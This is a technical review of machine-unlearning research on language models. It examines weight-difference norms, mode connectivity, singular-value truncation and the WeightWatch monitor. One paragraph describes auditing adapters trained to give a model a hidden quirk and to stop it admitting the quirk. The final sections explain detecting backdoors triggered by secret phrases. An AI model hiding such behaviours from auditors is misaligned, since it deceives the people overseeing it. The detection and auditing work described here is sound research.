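In both the 1% and 10% settings, half of the task vector produced about 95% of the full vector's drop on the forget set. It did only a third of the full vector's damage to the retain set at 1%, and about two thirds at 10%. The norm of the full vector therefore overstates how far the weights had to move.

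At 1%, the model kept about as much of the retain set with separate factors as with halving, and forgot somewhat more. At 10%, the two methods were nearly equal on extraction strength, though the statistical comparison with the retrained model still favoured separate factors. So where the change falls across entries seems to matter here, but less than its overall size.

Cai and colleagues set the smallest entries to zero in the 1% setting, and all the reported scores stayed the same to three decimals. They give the amount removed as 0.5, apparently meaning half of the entries.

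The separate factors also varied with depth, with more of them close to 0 or 1 in the first and last layers than in the middle layers. Cai and colleagues suggest that early layers handle surface features such as names, middle layers handle syntax, and late layers handle meaning, and that of these only syntax is the same for the forgotten and retained authors. A simple control would be to compute the same factors for two random groups of retained authors. If the first and last layers still stood out, the pattern would have little to do with the forget set.

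### Distance per block in detoxification

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, measured updates that came from training a model to suppress something. Their task was to make GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Gemma-2B write less toxic text, using prompts that each have a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Their method, REPO, attaches a small classifier to the final block. The classifier learns to tell from a token's hidden state whether the token belongs to a toxic continuation, and the language model learns to make it fail:

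$$\min_w\;\alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{class}}.$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on non-toxic text differ from the original model's, and $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error. REPO was compared with NPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the non-toxic continuation over the toxic one.

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues plotted the average relative L2 distance between the unlearned and original weights in each block (for a matrix, the relative Frobenius norm). REPO, NPO and DPO all changed later blocks more than earlier ones. REPO changed the weights much more than the other two, especially from the middle of the network onwards. The researchers argue that this is because REPO's loss acts on the final block's hidden states, which concentrates the learning signal in deep layers, whereas NPO and DPO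 act on output probabilities and spread their updates more widely.

This explanation seems incomplete. The model computes its output probabilities from the final block's hidden state, using only a rescaling and one more matrix, so the gradients of NPO and DPO enter the stack of blocks at the same place as REPO's. REPO's gradients may well push the final hidden state in a different direction, but the position of the loss alone can't explain much. One could test the effect of position by moving the classifier to a middle block, which REPO's design allows. Later blocks would then receive gradients only from the retain term.

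The learning rate is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. REPO's learning rate was twice NPO's and DPO's on GPT-2 Small and five times theirs on GPT-2 Medium. On Gemma-2B it was five times DPO's and ten times NPO's. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also limited the size of the gradients for NPO and DPO but not for REPO. They don't say which of the three models the plot shows. If it shows Gemma-2B, the distances are those of LoRA updates.

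A higher learning rate could even make the gap widen with depth. Suppose NPO moves an early block by 0.1% and a late block by 0.4%, and REPO moves every block three times as far. The gap is then 0.2 percentage points in the early block and 0.8 in the late one, even though both methods spread their changes across layers in the same proportions. REPO favours deep layers more than NPO does only if the ratio of REPO's distance to NPO's grows with depth.

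REPO also removed more toxicity than NPO. On prompts from outside the training data, it lowered GPT-2 Small's toxicity score from 0.51 to 0.21, while NPO lowered it to 0.24. Comparing the weight changes at equal forgetting would be more informative, since a longer NPO run would presumably have moved the weights further too. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues care about these distances partly because they connect larger changes with resistance to relearning.

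They also compared each MLP hidden unit's key and value vectors before and after unlearning. The key vector is the unit's weights in the up-projection, and the value vector is its weights in the down-projection. For the 2,000 units most aligned with a toxicity direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors stayed very close to 1 under all three methods, though it dropped slightly more under REPO. They conclude that REPO doesn't rely on large weight updates, which seems to contradict the block distances.

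The two measurements are compatible, because cosine similarity is very insensitive to small changes. If a vector moves at a right angle to itself by a fraction $r$ of its length, the cosine similarity between its old and new versions is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\approx 1-\frac{r^2}{2}.$$

Changing a vector by 0.5% gives a cosine similarity of 0.99999 with the original, and changing it by 2% gives 0.9998. Both values would appear at the top of a plot, although the second change is four times as large. So cosine similarities near 1 don't show that REPO made small updates compared with other methods.

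### Why norms differ between layers and matrices

Attention and MLP matrices have different sizes, so the raw norms of their changes are hard to compare. In Llama-3.2-1B, the query matrix has 2,048 by 2,048 entries, the key and value matrices have 512 by 2,048 each, and each of the three MLP matrices has 2,048 by 8,192. If every entry moved by the same amount $\delta$, the Frobenius norm of the change would be $2{,}048\,\delta$ for the query matrix, $1{,}024\,\delta$ for the key matrix and $4{,}096\,\delta$ for each MLP matrix. The MLP would account for about 83% of the squared norm of the block's update because it holds that share of the block's weights.

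Dividing the norm of the change by the square root of the number of entries corrects for matrix size. Dividing it by the norm of the original matrix also corrects for the scale of the weights, but the two measures can rank layers differently. Suppose an early matrix has norm 50 and changes by 0.5, while a late one of the same shape has norm 100 and changes by 0.8. The late matrix changes more in absolute terms but less in relative terms, by 0.8% against 1%. The TOFU heat maps show absolute changes and the REPO plot shows relative ones, so their agreement that change grows with depth is only loose.

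Averaging relative changes within a block is also difficult because blocks contain small vectors, such as biases and scaling factors, alongside the large matrices. If a matrix of norm 100 moves by 1 and a vector of norm 1 moves by 0.1, their relative changes are 1% and 10%, and the average is 5.5%. Treating all these weights as one long vector gives about 1%. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't say how they formed their average.

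Some profiles of change across layers follow from which weights the experimenter allowed to change. The original version of RMU, for example, trains only three layers, so the weight difference is exactly zero in all the others, whatever the forget set contains.

A weight difference can even cause forgetting without using any gradient from the forget set. Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Second-Order Information Matters*, tested such a method, Fisher Forgetting, on GPT-Neo and OPT, two older families of open models. It adds random noise to the weights:

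$$\Delta W=(\mu\sigma^2)^{1/4}\,H^{-1/4}\odot M.$$

The entries of $M$ are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $H$ is an estimate of the retain loss's curvature, so the method adds more noise to weights that the retain set constrains less. The forget set determines only how many rounds of noise the method adds.

With the published settings, $\mu=\sigma=0.001$, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of up to 0.0056 per round. By comparison, 125 steps of sign descent at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can move an entry by at most 0.00125. The noise was probably about equally strong in every layer, because Gu and colleagues' curvature estimate starts as the identity matrix and changes noticeably only if gradients are much larger than they usually are in language models.

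Gu and colleagues trained the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo on company emails until it had memorised 20 of the 128 they checked. Fisher Forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, reduced this to 8, gradient ascent to 9, and retraining to 0. Although the noise worked about as well as gradient ascent, ranking the layers by the norm of the noise update would not show where the model had stored the emails.

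Layer profiles would be easier to interpret next to a control, such as the profile from fine-tuning the original model on unrelated text with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. If both profiles grew with depth in the same way, the growth would not be evidence of forgetting. The task vector is already a partial control, since it comes from ordinary fine-tuning and also grows with depth.

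### Paths between original, unlearned and retrained models

The size of a weight difference is also not enough to determine whether the weights moved towards those of a retrained model. Gu and colleagues state the usual goal of unlearning in terms of weights. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, should be zero between the distribution of weights that unlearning produces and the distribution that retraining produces. If it is zero, no function of the weights can distinguish the two procedures.

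One unlearned model and one retrained model are far too small a sample to estimate the divergence between the distributions of unlearned and retrained models over a hundred million or more weights. Comparing histograms of the two models' weights doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling the entries of a matrix would ruin the model but leave the histogram unchanged.

Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, compare models by testing what lies between them. They draw a path $\phi(t)$ through weight space from one model, $w_1$ at $t=0$, to another, $w_2$ at $t=1$, and look for barriers. With $L_r$ and $L_f$ as the losses on the retain and forget sets, a path between two unlearned models has no barrier if, for every $t$,

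$$L_r(\phi(t))\le(1-t)L_r(w_1)+t\,L_r(w_2),$$
$$L_f(\phi(t))\ge(1-t)L_f(w_1)+t\,L_f(w_2).$$

The models along the path must retain performance on the retain set and unlearn the forget set at least as well as a weighted average of the two end models. Cheng and Amiri use straight paths and curved ones that bend through a trained midpoint. They evaluate 16 models along each path, mostly with the benchmarks' own scores.

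The models $w_0+t\,\Delta W$ form a straight path from the original model to the unlearned one as $t$, the fraction of the weight difference applied, grows from 0 to 1. Cheng and Amiri found that behaviour often stayed close to the original for much of the path and then changed quickly. With the task vector, half of the difference already caused nearly all the forgetting. In both cases, forgetting was far from proportional to distance.

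On MUSE, verbatim recall fell earlier along this straight path than the ability to answer questions about the text. Cheng and Amiri infer that unlearning first suppresses the wording and later removes the knowledge. But training doesn't follow this path, so the changes may not happen in that order during training. Long passages are also harder to reproduce exactly than short answers. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.95, it completes 3 tokens correctly 86% of the time and 100 tokens correctly 0.6% of the time. MUSE gives credit for partial matches, which weakens this effect, but verbatim recall would probably fall first even if the model lost wording and knowledge at the same rate.

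On MUSE, models unlearned with the same method but different random seeds usually had a smooth path between them. With NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, the models along the path also forgot well and kept their utility. With gradient ascent, GD and RMU, some of the smooth paths joined models that had unlearned badly.

A smooth path is therefore not a sign of good unlearning. On TOFU, the largest barrier fell from 18.1 for a 1B model forgetting 1% of the authors to 0 for an 8B model forgetting 10%, while the quality of the unlearning got worse. The optimiser also mattered. The largest barrier averaged 8.1 between a model from a first-order optimiser and one from a second-order optimiser, which also uses the loss's curvature, compared with 3.0 between two ordinary runs that differed only in their seed. This fits Choi and colleagues' evidence that the optimiser helps determine where the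 weights end up.

Nearby weights can behave differently even without a barrier between them, and the difference may not show up in forgetting scores. Along a path between two RMU models on MUSE's news articles, the forgetting scores (recall and question answering) hardly changed, but the privacy score, based on membership inference, ranged from about +100 to −100.

Cheng and Amiri also drew straight paths from retrained models to unlearned ones. For most methods, scores on the forget set didn't change smoothly along the path, even when the models at both ends were about equally useful. NPO was the only exception. They conclude that most approximate unlearning is "mechanistically distinct" from retraining, meaning that the unlearned model behaves similarly but works differently inside. They base this on a finding by Lubana and colleagues that two models joined by a straight, barrier-free path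 tend to use similar features for their predictions.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. As Cheng and Amiri state it, Lubana and colleagues found that connected models share mechanisms, which doesn't imply that unconnected models have different ones. Inferring shared mechanisms from connected models also gives an odd result for gradient ascent. Straight paths connect it to all the other methods, with forget-set scores changing smoothly along them, and Cheng and Amiri take this to mean that all the methods handle the forget set similarly. But gradient ascent often destroys a model, and in Cai and colleagues' 10% runs it reduced utility to zero. If the models at both ends of a path score near zero on the forget set, the models between them are likely to do so too, whatever their mechanisms.

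The choice of metric may also create some of the roughness. With TOFU's p-value, the retrained end of the path gets a perfect score by definition. Small changes in a model's answers can make a p-value fall sharply, so a gradual change in behaviour could look abrupt. Measures of overlap with the original answers, which Cheng and Amiri also use, are safer evidence.

Cheng and Amiri don't discuss a path from the original model to the retrained one, which would be a useful control. On TOFU, both models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on mostly the same data, so they may well be connected. If they are, a method that barely moved the weights would also seem connected to the retrained model, just because it stayed near the original. NPO's gradient shrinks as the model becomes less likely to give the answer being unlearned, so this could explain its exceptional result, but checking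 would require the norms of the updates.

A more direct test would compute, for each matrix, the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $w_R-w_0$, where $w_R$ are the retrained model's weights. A value near 1 would mean that unlearning moved the weights towards those of the retrained model, and a value near 0 would mean that it moved them in an unrelated direction. Retraining with another random seed would show how high the similarity can realistically be, because two retrained models don't lie in exactly the same direction from the original either.

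## Singular values of the difference and the effect of truncating it

Norms and paths treat the weight difference as a whole, so they can't show whether a few directions within each matrix cause the forgetting. Truncation tests this directly. For each matrix, the experimenter computes the SVD of $\Delta W$, keeps the $k$ largest pieces and adds them to the original weights:

$$W_k = W + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

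At $k=0$ this gives the original model, and with every piece included it gives the unlearned model. For values of $k$ in between, the experimenter measures how much the model has forgotten and how well it does on other tasks. If eight pieces per matrix lower the forget-set score almost as far as the full update does, those eight are enough to cause the forgetting. If the score falls only when $k$ reaches the hundreds, the forgetting depends on many weaker pieces.

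A brief search found neither such a curve nor a full spectrum for a GD, NPO or RMU update to a text-only model. The nearest evidence comes from models that also take images as input and from other kinds of fine-tuning. This evidence needs careful interpretation because truncation changes several things at once.

### What a truncation curve needs for comparison

Truncation lowers the norm of the update as well as its rank. If the top 20 singular components hold a quarter of the squared Frobenius norm and reproduce 95% of the forgetting, that alone is not strong evidence that those 20 directions matter, because scaling down the whole update may do as well. Halving every entry of $\Delta W$ also leaves a quarter of the squared norm, and when Cai and colleagues halved their task vector on TOFU, it still produced about 95% of the drop on the forget set.

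A control with matched Frobenius norm addresses this. The experimenter multiplies all of $\Delta W$ by $\|\Delta W_k\|_F/\|\Delta W\|_F$, where $\Delta W_k$ is the truncated update, and compares the model that has this scaled update with the one that has the truncated update. The choice of directions matters only if the truncated update causes more forgetting than the scaled one, or causes the same forgetting with less damage.

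Two other controls test whether the order of the pieces matters. Bottom-$k$ keeps the $k$ smallest pieces, and random-$k$ keeps $k$ pieces drawn at random. Bottom-$k$ can also serve as a removal test, since keeping the bottom 2,028 of 2,048 pieces deletes the top 20. If the model still forgets without them, the top 20 are not necessary for forgetting, though they may be sufficient. For equal $k$, top-$k$ always has the largest norm, so these comparisons also need rescaling.

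The last control is a LoRA update trained from the start with rank $k$. It shows whether an update of that rank can produce the forgetting, but not how the full-rank update did so, because training restricted to rank $k$ may reach a solution that unrestricted training would not.

The precision of the saved weights also affects the tail of the spectrum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can shift an entry by up to 0.00006. That is about a twentieth of the most that sign descent could move an entry in the earlier 125-step example, and many entries will move much less. Rounding errors have no preferred direction, so they add many small singular values unrelated to forgetting.

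### The best approximation in norm

Keeping the largest pieces is the best way to approximate a matrix at a given rank, if the Frobenius norm measures the error. This is the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. For every matrix $Z$ of rank at most $k$,

$$\|\Delta W-Z\|_F^2\;\ge\;\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2,$$

and the truncated update reaches this bound. It is also the best choice if the error is measured by its largest singular value.

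The Frobenius norm gives every input direction equal weight, but a model's real inputs favour some directions over others. Let $C$ be the average of $aa^{\top}$ over the inputs $a$ that the matrix receives on forget-set text. The average squared error in the matrix's output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(\Delta W-Z)\,a\|^2=\|(\Delta W-Z)\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2.$$

Minimising this error requires truncating the SVD of $\Delta W\,C^{1/2}$, whose largest singular components may be quite different from those of $\Delta W$.

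For example, suppose $\Delta W$ has two pieces, of sizes 10 and 3. Keeping only the first preserves 100/109, or 92%, of the squared norm. But if a forget-set input has a component of 0.1 along $v_1$ and 2 along $v_2$, the first piece changes the output by 1 and the second by 6. The truncated update preserves only 1/37, or less than 3%, of the squared change in the output.

Even the version of the theorem weighted by $C$ applies to only one matrix at a time. A behavioural test is still needed because later layers may amplify a small error or cancel a large one, and errors can accumulate when every matrix is truncated at once.

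### Unlearning adapters in multimodal models

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, measured the singular values of actual unlearning updates. They used Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, multimodal models that take images as well as text. They first trained both models on invented medical reports and labour contracts, then made them unlearn the contents in a series of up to 100 requests, each covering seven people. For each request, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the original model with the GD objective, then merged all the adapters into a single update.

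On average, the four largest pieces of an adapter's update to a matrix held 74.1% of the squared norm, and the six largest held 89.6%. These shares could reflect either mild or strong concentration, depending on the adapters' rank, which Wang and colleagues don't give. A flat spectrum would put 50% in the top four pieces and 75% in the top six at rank 8, but only 6% and 9% at rank 64.

These figures rule out an update that is close to rank one in most matrices. The fifth and sixth pieces together held 15.5% on average, so the second, third and fourth must each have averaged at least 7.75%. This leaves at most 51% for the first piece, which implies an average stable rank of at least about 2.

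Wang and colleagues keep the six largest pieces of each update. They first write all the adapters in shared coordinates, which leaves the singular values unchanged. After selecting the six pieces, they apply "capacity control", which shrinks any row of the update whose norm is above the 95th percentile. The last step before adding the updates, "reconfiguration", deals with pieces from different requests that work against each other. The overlap between two pieces $p$ and $q$ is

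$$\langle \sigma_p u_p v_p^{\top},\,\sigma_q u_q v_q^{\top}\rangle=\sigma_p\sigma_q\,(u_p^{\top}u_q)(v_p^{\top}v_q),$$

and a negative value means that they partly cancel when added. Reconfiguration adjusts the directions so that fewer pairs do this, while staying close to the original geometry.

The researchers tested combinations of these steps on Qwen2-VL-7B after 50 requests. The table shows percent accuracy on questions with an image and on text-only questions. Lower accuracy is better on the forget set, and higher is better on the retain set.

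| Merging procedure | Forget, image | Forget, text | Retain, image | Retain, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.0 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
| Add the adapters directly | 47.9 | 51.6 | 80.7 | 70.5 |
| Reconfiguration | 43.5 | 46.7 | 78.6 | 68.3 |
| Selection and reconfiguration | 33.5 | 38.9 | 83.1 | 68.9 |
| Capacity control and reconfiguration | 34.3 | 39.8 | 82.2 | 68.1 |
| Selection and capacity control | 36.0 | 41.2 | 84.2 | 69.8 |
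| All three | 31.4 | 36.5 | 85.4 | 70.6 |

When reconfiguration was already in use, keeping only the top six pieces of each update discarded about a tenth of its squared norm, but the merged model's forgetting increased by 10 points on image questions and its retention also improved. The discarded pieces may have interfered with other requests' updates. Alternatively, reconfiguration has to adjust the directions of 50 adapters together, and it may work better with fewer directions. Capacity control helped nearly as much without removing any pieces, which suggests that the benefit isn't specific to discarding the smallest ones.

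The table has no row for selection alone, so it doesn't show what truncation does to a plain sum of adapters. It also can't show what truncation does to a single adapter, the case that matters most here. There is no sweep over $k$ either. Wang and colleagues point out that the best rank-$k$ approximation in norm need not be the best for unlearning, and they justify choosing $k = 6$ by the spectrum and these results.

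The scale of the merged update probably also matters. In a separate comparison in the same paper, task arithmetic, which also adds up the adapters, scores 42.8% on the forgotten image questions and 76.5% on the retained ones, while direct addition scores 47.9% and 80.7%. The two methods presumably differ in the multiplier applied to the sum. The difference of about five points is half as large as the gain from selection.

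Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the adapters' leading directions are partly general. They merged 20 adapters without reconfiguration, leaving out one at a time, and tested each merged model on the people whose adapter was missing. Accuracy was on average only 5.6 points higher than with a model unlearned using the missing adapter alone, and in one case it was no higher. Adapters trained on other people's documents therefore caused much of the forgetting.

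The output directions of different adapters also overlapped more than their input directions, with averages of 0.081 and 0.012 on a scale where 1 means identical subspaces. Two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the width of Qwen2-VL-7B's residual stream, would overlap by about 0.002. The adapters may respond to different documents but push the output in partly shared directions, perhaps towards not answering. If so, a large singular piece in an unlearning update could be part of a general suppression of answers and reveal little about where the model stores a particular fact.

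### Dropping weak pieces during unlearning

Weak pieces can also be removed earlier, from the gradient at each training step. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, do this because they expect weak pieces to be where forgetting and retention conflict. The gradient of the unlearning objective is $G=G_f+G_r$, the sum of the gradients of the forget and retain losses. For each of its singular pieces,

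$$\sigma_i u_i = G_f v_i + G_r v_i.$$

A small $\sigma_i$ can mean that both terms on the right are small, or that they are large and nearly cancel. For the second case, Bai and colleagues show that if the lengths of the two terms add up to at least $\xi$, and $\sigma_i\le\rho\,\xi$, then the cosine similarity between the terms is at most $2\rho^2-1$. For $\rho=0.1$ this bound is $-0.98$, so the terms point in nearly opposite directions.

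This identifies pieces on which the two losses conflict, but dropping them isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose that along $u_i$ the forget term is 5 and the retain term is $-4.9$, so that $\sigma_i=0.1$. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ along this piece lowers the forget loss by about $0.5\eta$ and raises the retain loss by about $0.49\eta$. Skipping the piece avoids the rise in retain loss but gives up a slightly larger drop in forget loss. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much one values forgetting and retention.

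The gains on text are small. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, Bai and colleagues added truncation to two existing methods. One trains the model to give high-entropy (very uncertain) answers about the forgotten authors, and the other trains it to give replies such as "I don't know". The average of the utility and forgetting scores rose in five of six settings, with a mean gain of 0.0125 over all six. About four fifths of the total gain came from the two settings where the model had to forget only 1% of the authors. The exception was the high-entropy method at 5%, where forgetting improved but utility fell from 0.752 to 0.728.

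They also varied how many of the gradient's singular components to keep at each step, using an image classifier that had to forget 10% of its training images. They scored each setting by its average distance from a retrained classifier on four measures, in percentage points. The distance was 1.21 without truncation and 1.10 when they kept 70% of the components, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. Keeping only the strongest 10% was evidently not enough in this experiment. The distance rose to 1.86, and the classifier forgot less. It was still right on 98.3% of the images it should have forgotten, compared with 97.1% at the 70% setting and 94.6% for the retrained classifier.

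Choi and colleagues did nearly the opposite on TOFU by flattening the gradient's spectrum, and utility also improved. The two experiments used different models and objectives, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that weak pieces are harmful in general. Neither experiment truncated the finished update, whose rank can be much higher than any single step's.

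### Truncation after ordinary fine-tuning

Full truncation curves exist for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of three chat models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on four classification datasets that encourage shortcuts. In CivilComments, comments that mention certain identity groups are more likely to be labeled "toxic", so a model can score well by reacting to the mention. In the other three datasets, word overlap between two texts predicts many of the answers. Sun and Troitskii measured reliance on the shortcut as the accuracy gap between groups of examples where it works and groups where it fails.

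Sun and Troitskii then truncated the weight differences, keeping between 5% and 90% of the singular components in every matrix. For all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best level of truncation narrowed the gap by 23% to 68%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. That level always kept between 5% and 20% of the components. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the best level for each combination was chosen after seeing the results. Sun and Troitskii also claim a reduction of up to five times in their abstract, but 68% is a reduction of about three times.

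Most of the pieces were dispensable for the task, but this could not be predicted from the singular values. In the four MLP layers that Sun and Troitskii examined, it took about 73–78% of the pieces to reach 90% of the squared norm. A matrix of independent random numbers with the shape of Qwen2.5-0.5B's MLP matrices, 896 by 4,864, would need about 79%, so by this measure the updates were nearly as spread out as noise. The spectra also looked almost the same for all four datasets. With a spectrum like this, the top fifth of the pieces can hold at most about 70% of the squared norm, so truncation removed at least 30% of it with little loss of accuracy.

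Sun and Troitskii conclude from the effects of truncation alone that the model's response to the task lies in the top singular directions and its response to the shortcut in the tail. Their controls on CivilComments support part of this conclusion. Bottom-$k$ lost accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, and random-$k$ fell between bottom-$k$ and top-$k$. LoRA updates with ranks from 16 to 256 mostly had a gap close to that of full fine-tuning, and where a low rank narrowed the gap, accuracy was lower too. So limiting rank during training doesn't have the same effect as truncating afterwards.

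Sun and Troitskii did not include a control with matched norm, however. At equal $k$, top-$k$ retains more of the update than random-$k$ or bottom-$k$, which could by itself explain why it retains more of the task. Multiplying the whole update by one half might also narrow the gap with little loss on the task. Sun and Troitskii accept that some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, but don't estimate how much.

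Sun and Troitskii also built a case where truncation could only undo the fine-tuning. They put a fixed marker in front of every negative film review, so that the marker alone predicted the label. On test reviews where the marker was uninformative, the fine-tuned model was right only 51% of the time, with a gap of 0.83. The model before fine-tuning was right 88% of the time and had almost no gap. As truncation became more severe, accuracy rose and the gap shrank, reaching 87% and 0.04 when 5% of the pieces remained. They had predicted this because an update containing only a shortcut has no separate task response to preserve. But shrinking the update to zero would also lead back to the earlier model, so the result isn't evidence for their explanation over that one.

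This case may be the closer analogy for unlearning, because an unlearning run starts from a model that already does everything else and mostly has to teach it to stop giving certain answers. For the smallest model in the marker experiment, keeping 20% of the pieces narrowed the gap by only about a quarter, whereas keeping 5% removed nearly all of it. If unlearning updates behave similarly, forgetting would survive moderate truncation, but the original answers would return under severe truncation. This is a guess based on a sentiment classifier, but a truncation curve for GD or NPO would test it without further training.

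Some LoRA updates have a much more concentrated spectrum. Model auditors have studied adapters trained first to give a model a hidden quirk and then to stop it from admitting to the quirk. In one such adapter, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each matrix often made the quirk easy to discover when the developers had taught it through synthetic documents, but helped little when they had taught it through chat transcripts. The largest component may encode the quirk while the smaller ones encode the training against admitting it, but this is unverified.

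TOFU would allow a similar experiment. The weight difference between the pretrained model and the unlearned one includes the fine-tuning that taught the model about the invented authors and the unlearning that followed. If the components with smaller singular values contain more of the unlearning, removing them by truncation should restore some of the forgotten answers.

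## Detecting erased topics from the singular directions of the difference

Truncation tests whether a few singular directions are enough to make a model forget. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested a weaker claim, that a model's hidden states line up unusually well with the largest singular directions when the erased topic comes up. They designed their method, WeightWatch, mainly to catch backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a secret phrase in the prompt. Someone who downloads a model can't collect examples of a phrase they don't know, or of a topic that the developer erased without announcing it. But they can often subtract the original model's weights from those of the model they downloaded.

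### The monitoring procedure

In each block, WeightWatch uses the two matrices that write to the residual stream: the attention output matrix and the MLP's down-projection. It computes the SVD of $\Delta W$ for each and keeps the 20 output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values. This gives 40 directions per block, each a unit vector in the residual stream.

The monitor then runs the unlearned model on ordinary text. After each block, it takes every token's residual-stream vector $a$ and computes its cosine similarity with each of the block's directions:

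$$\cos(a,u_i)=\frac{u_i^{\top}a}{\|a\|}.$$

For each direction, the monitor stores the lowest and highest values seen so far. It flags an input if any of the input's tokens falls outside the stored range by more than 0.01, a margin for numerical error, and then widens the range to include the new value. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's tokens. They skip the last three blocks, which helped with numerical stability.

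Because the first input widens the range, a second one like it may pass without a flag. A single Harry Potter conversation in the calibration text (the ordinary text that sets the ranges) could likewise keep later ones from being flagged. For the unlearning tests, the researchers therefore used GPT-4o-mini to filter the erased topic out of UltraChat, a public collection of chat conversations. About 30,000 conversations remained for each model.

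The motivation for using singular directions in WeightWatch is the simple case of training on a single input, which gives a rank-one update. In that case, the input direction $v_1$ is the training input, and $u_1$ comes from the summed output gradients. But WeightWatch monitors $u_1$, not $v_1$, so it also relies on the assumption that the residual stream points unusually far along $u_1$ mainly when the trained topic is present.

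### The false-positive bound

Suppose the monitor has processed $n-1$ ordinary inputs, and the next one comes from the same source. For one direction, take the highest cosine similarity in each input. Each of the $n$ inputs is equally likely to have the largest of these values, so the new one exceeds all the earlier ones with probability $1/n$. The same argument applies to the lowest values. With $t$ directions, the chance of at least one flag is at most the sum of the separate chances:

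$$P(\text{false positive})\;\le\;\frac{2t}{n}.$$

The directions don't have to be independent for this to hold.

A sample here is a whole input, such as one conversation. Counting each token as a sample would make $n$ hundreds of times larger and the bound misleadingly small, because a 500-token conversation also has 500 chances to leave the range.

A model with 32 blocks has $32\times 40=1{,}280$ directions, so the bound is $2{,}560/n$. It is uninformative until $n$ exceeds 2,560, because up to that point it is 100% or more. Zhong and Raghunathan set the ranges on nine tenths of the conversations and measured false positives on the rest. With 27,000 conversations the bound is 9.5%, and lowering it to 1% would require 256,000. Skipping the last three blocks reduces the number of directions, $t$, to 1,160 and the bound to 8.6%. Using separate ranges for user and model tokens doubles the bound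 for conversations that contain both, because each direction then has four limits instead of two.

The measured rates were much lower, between 0.74% and 1.79%. About 100 to 240 independent directions would produce these rates, so many of the monitored directions probably leave their ranges on the same unusual inputs. The 0.01 margin must also have prevented some flags. The bound doesn't cover inputs that differ from the calibration text, but false positives stayed below 1% on MMLU's academic questions, which are quite unlike ordinary chat.

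### Detection rates on three published models

Zhong and Raghunathan tested three unlearned models that other groups had released. The Harry Potter model is a chat version of Llama-2-7B that Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned on obfuscated facts about the books. Zephyr-RMU is Zephyr-7B after RMU was used to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The circuit-breaker model is a chat version of Llama-3-8B that Zou and colleagues trained to stop producing harmful content. Their method redirects hidden states, as RMU does.

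| Model | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False positives, calibration | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr-RMU | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit breaker | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The prompts column counts flags raised before the model writes anything, and the completions column also includes flags raised during its answer. The distinction matters because Zephyr-RMU and the circuit-breaker model often write nonsense about the erased topics, and garbled tokens alone could raise a flag. Including the answer added only two to six points, so most of the detection came from the prompt.

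The results lack a comparison with other topics missing from the calibration text. The filter removed Harry Potter, so questions about it were new to the monitor regardless of unlearning. If the researchers had also removed every conversation about chess, and the monitor had then flagged 80% of chess questions, the 91% for Harry Potter would be much weaker evidence that it detects unlearning. The low rate on MMLU makes such a result unlikely, but most of MMLU's subjects were still in the calibration text. One could also monitor the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, using the same directions and filtered conversations. A high rate of flags on Harry Potter questions there would show that the monitor was responding to the topic alone.

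### What the most extreme conversations contained

An auditor who doesn't know the erased topic can read the conversations that set the two ends of each range. For this test, Zhong and Raghunathan used 50,000 conversations without filtering out the erased topics. Two thirds came from WildChat, a collection of real users' chats, and the rest from UltraChat.

Many of the Harry Potter model's extreme conversations were about Harry Potter. In one, a user asked for a story about Hermione, and the model wrote one in which she went to the "Hogwarts School of Magiccraft". One of Zephyr-RMU's extreme conversations began with a news article about West Nile virus, and the model replied with disconnected words and Greek letters. In one of the circuit-breaker model's extreme conversations, a user asked in Ukrainian how to improve their online security habits. The answer began in Ukrainian and then broke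 down into fragments of several languages. The last two prompts were harmless, so the monitor also picked up side effects of unlearning.

The researchers also counted keywords in the roughly 5,100 extreme conversations for each model. The last column gives the range for three ordinary chat models, OLMo, Qwen and Llama. Their conversations came from a much larger set, so the comparison is rough.

| Keyword | Harry Potter model | Zephyr-RMU | Circuit breaker | Ordinary chat models |
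|---|---|---|---|---|
| "harry potter" | 94 | 2 | 4 | 1–3 |
| "hogwarts" | 72 | 4 | 2 | 1–4 |
| "virus" | 11 | 30 | 18 | 7–9 |
| "covid" | 13 | 31 | 14 | 8–9 |
| "vulnerabilit" | 16 | 18 | 33 | 9–13 |
| "cooking" | 52 | 79 | 76 | 18–43 |

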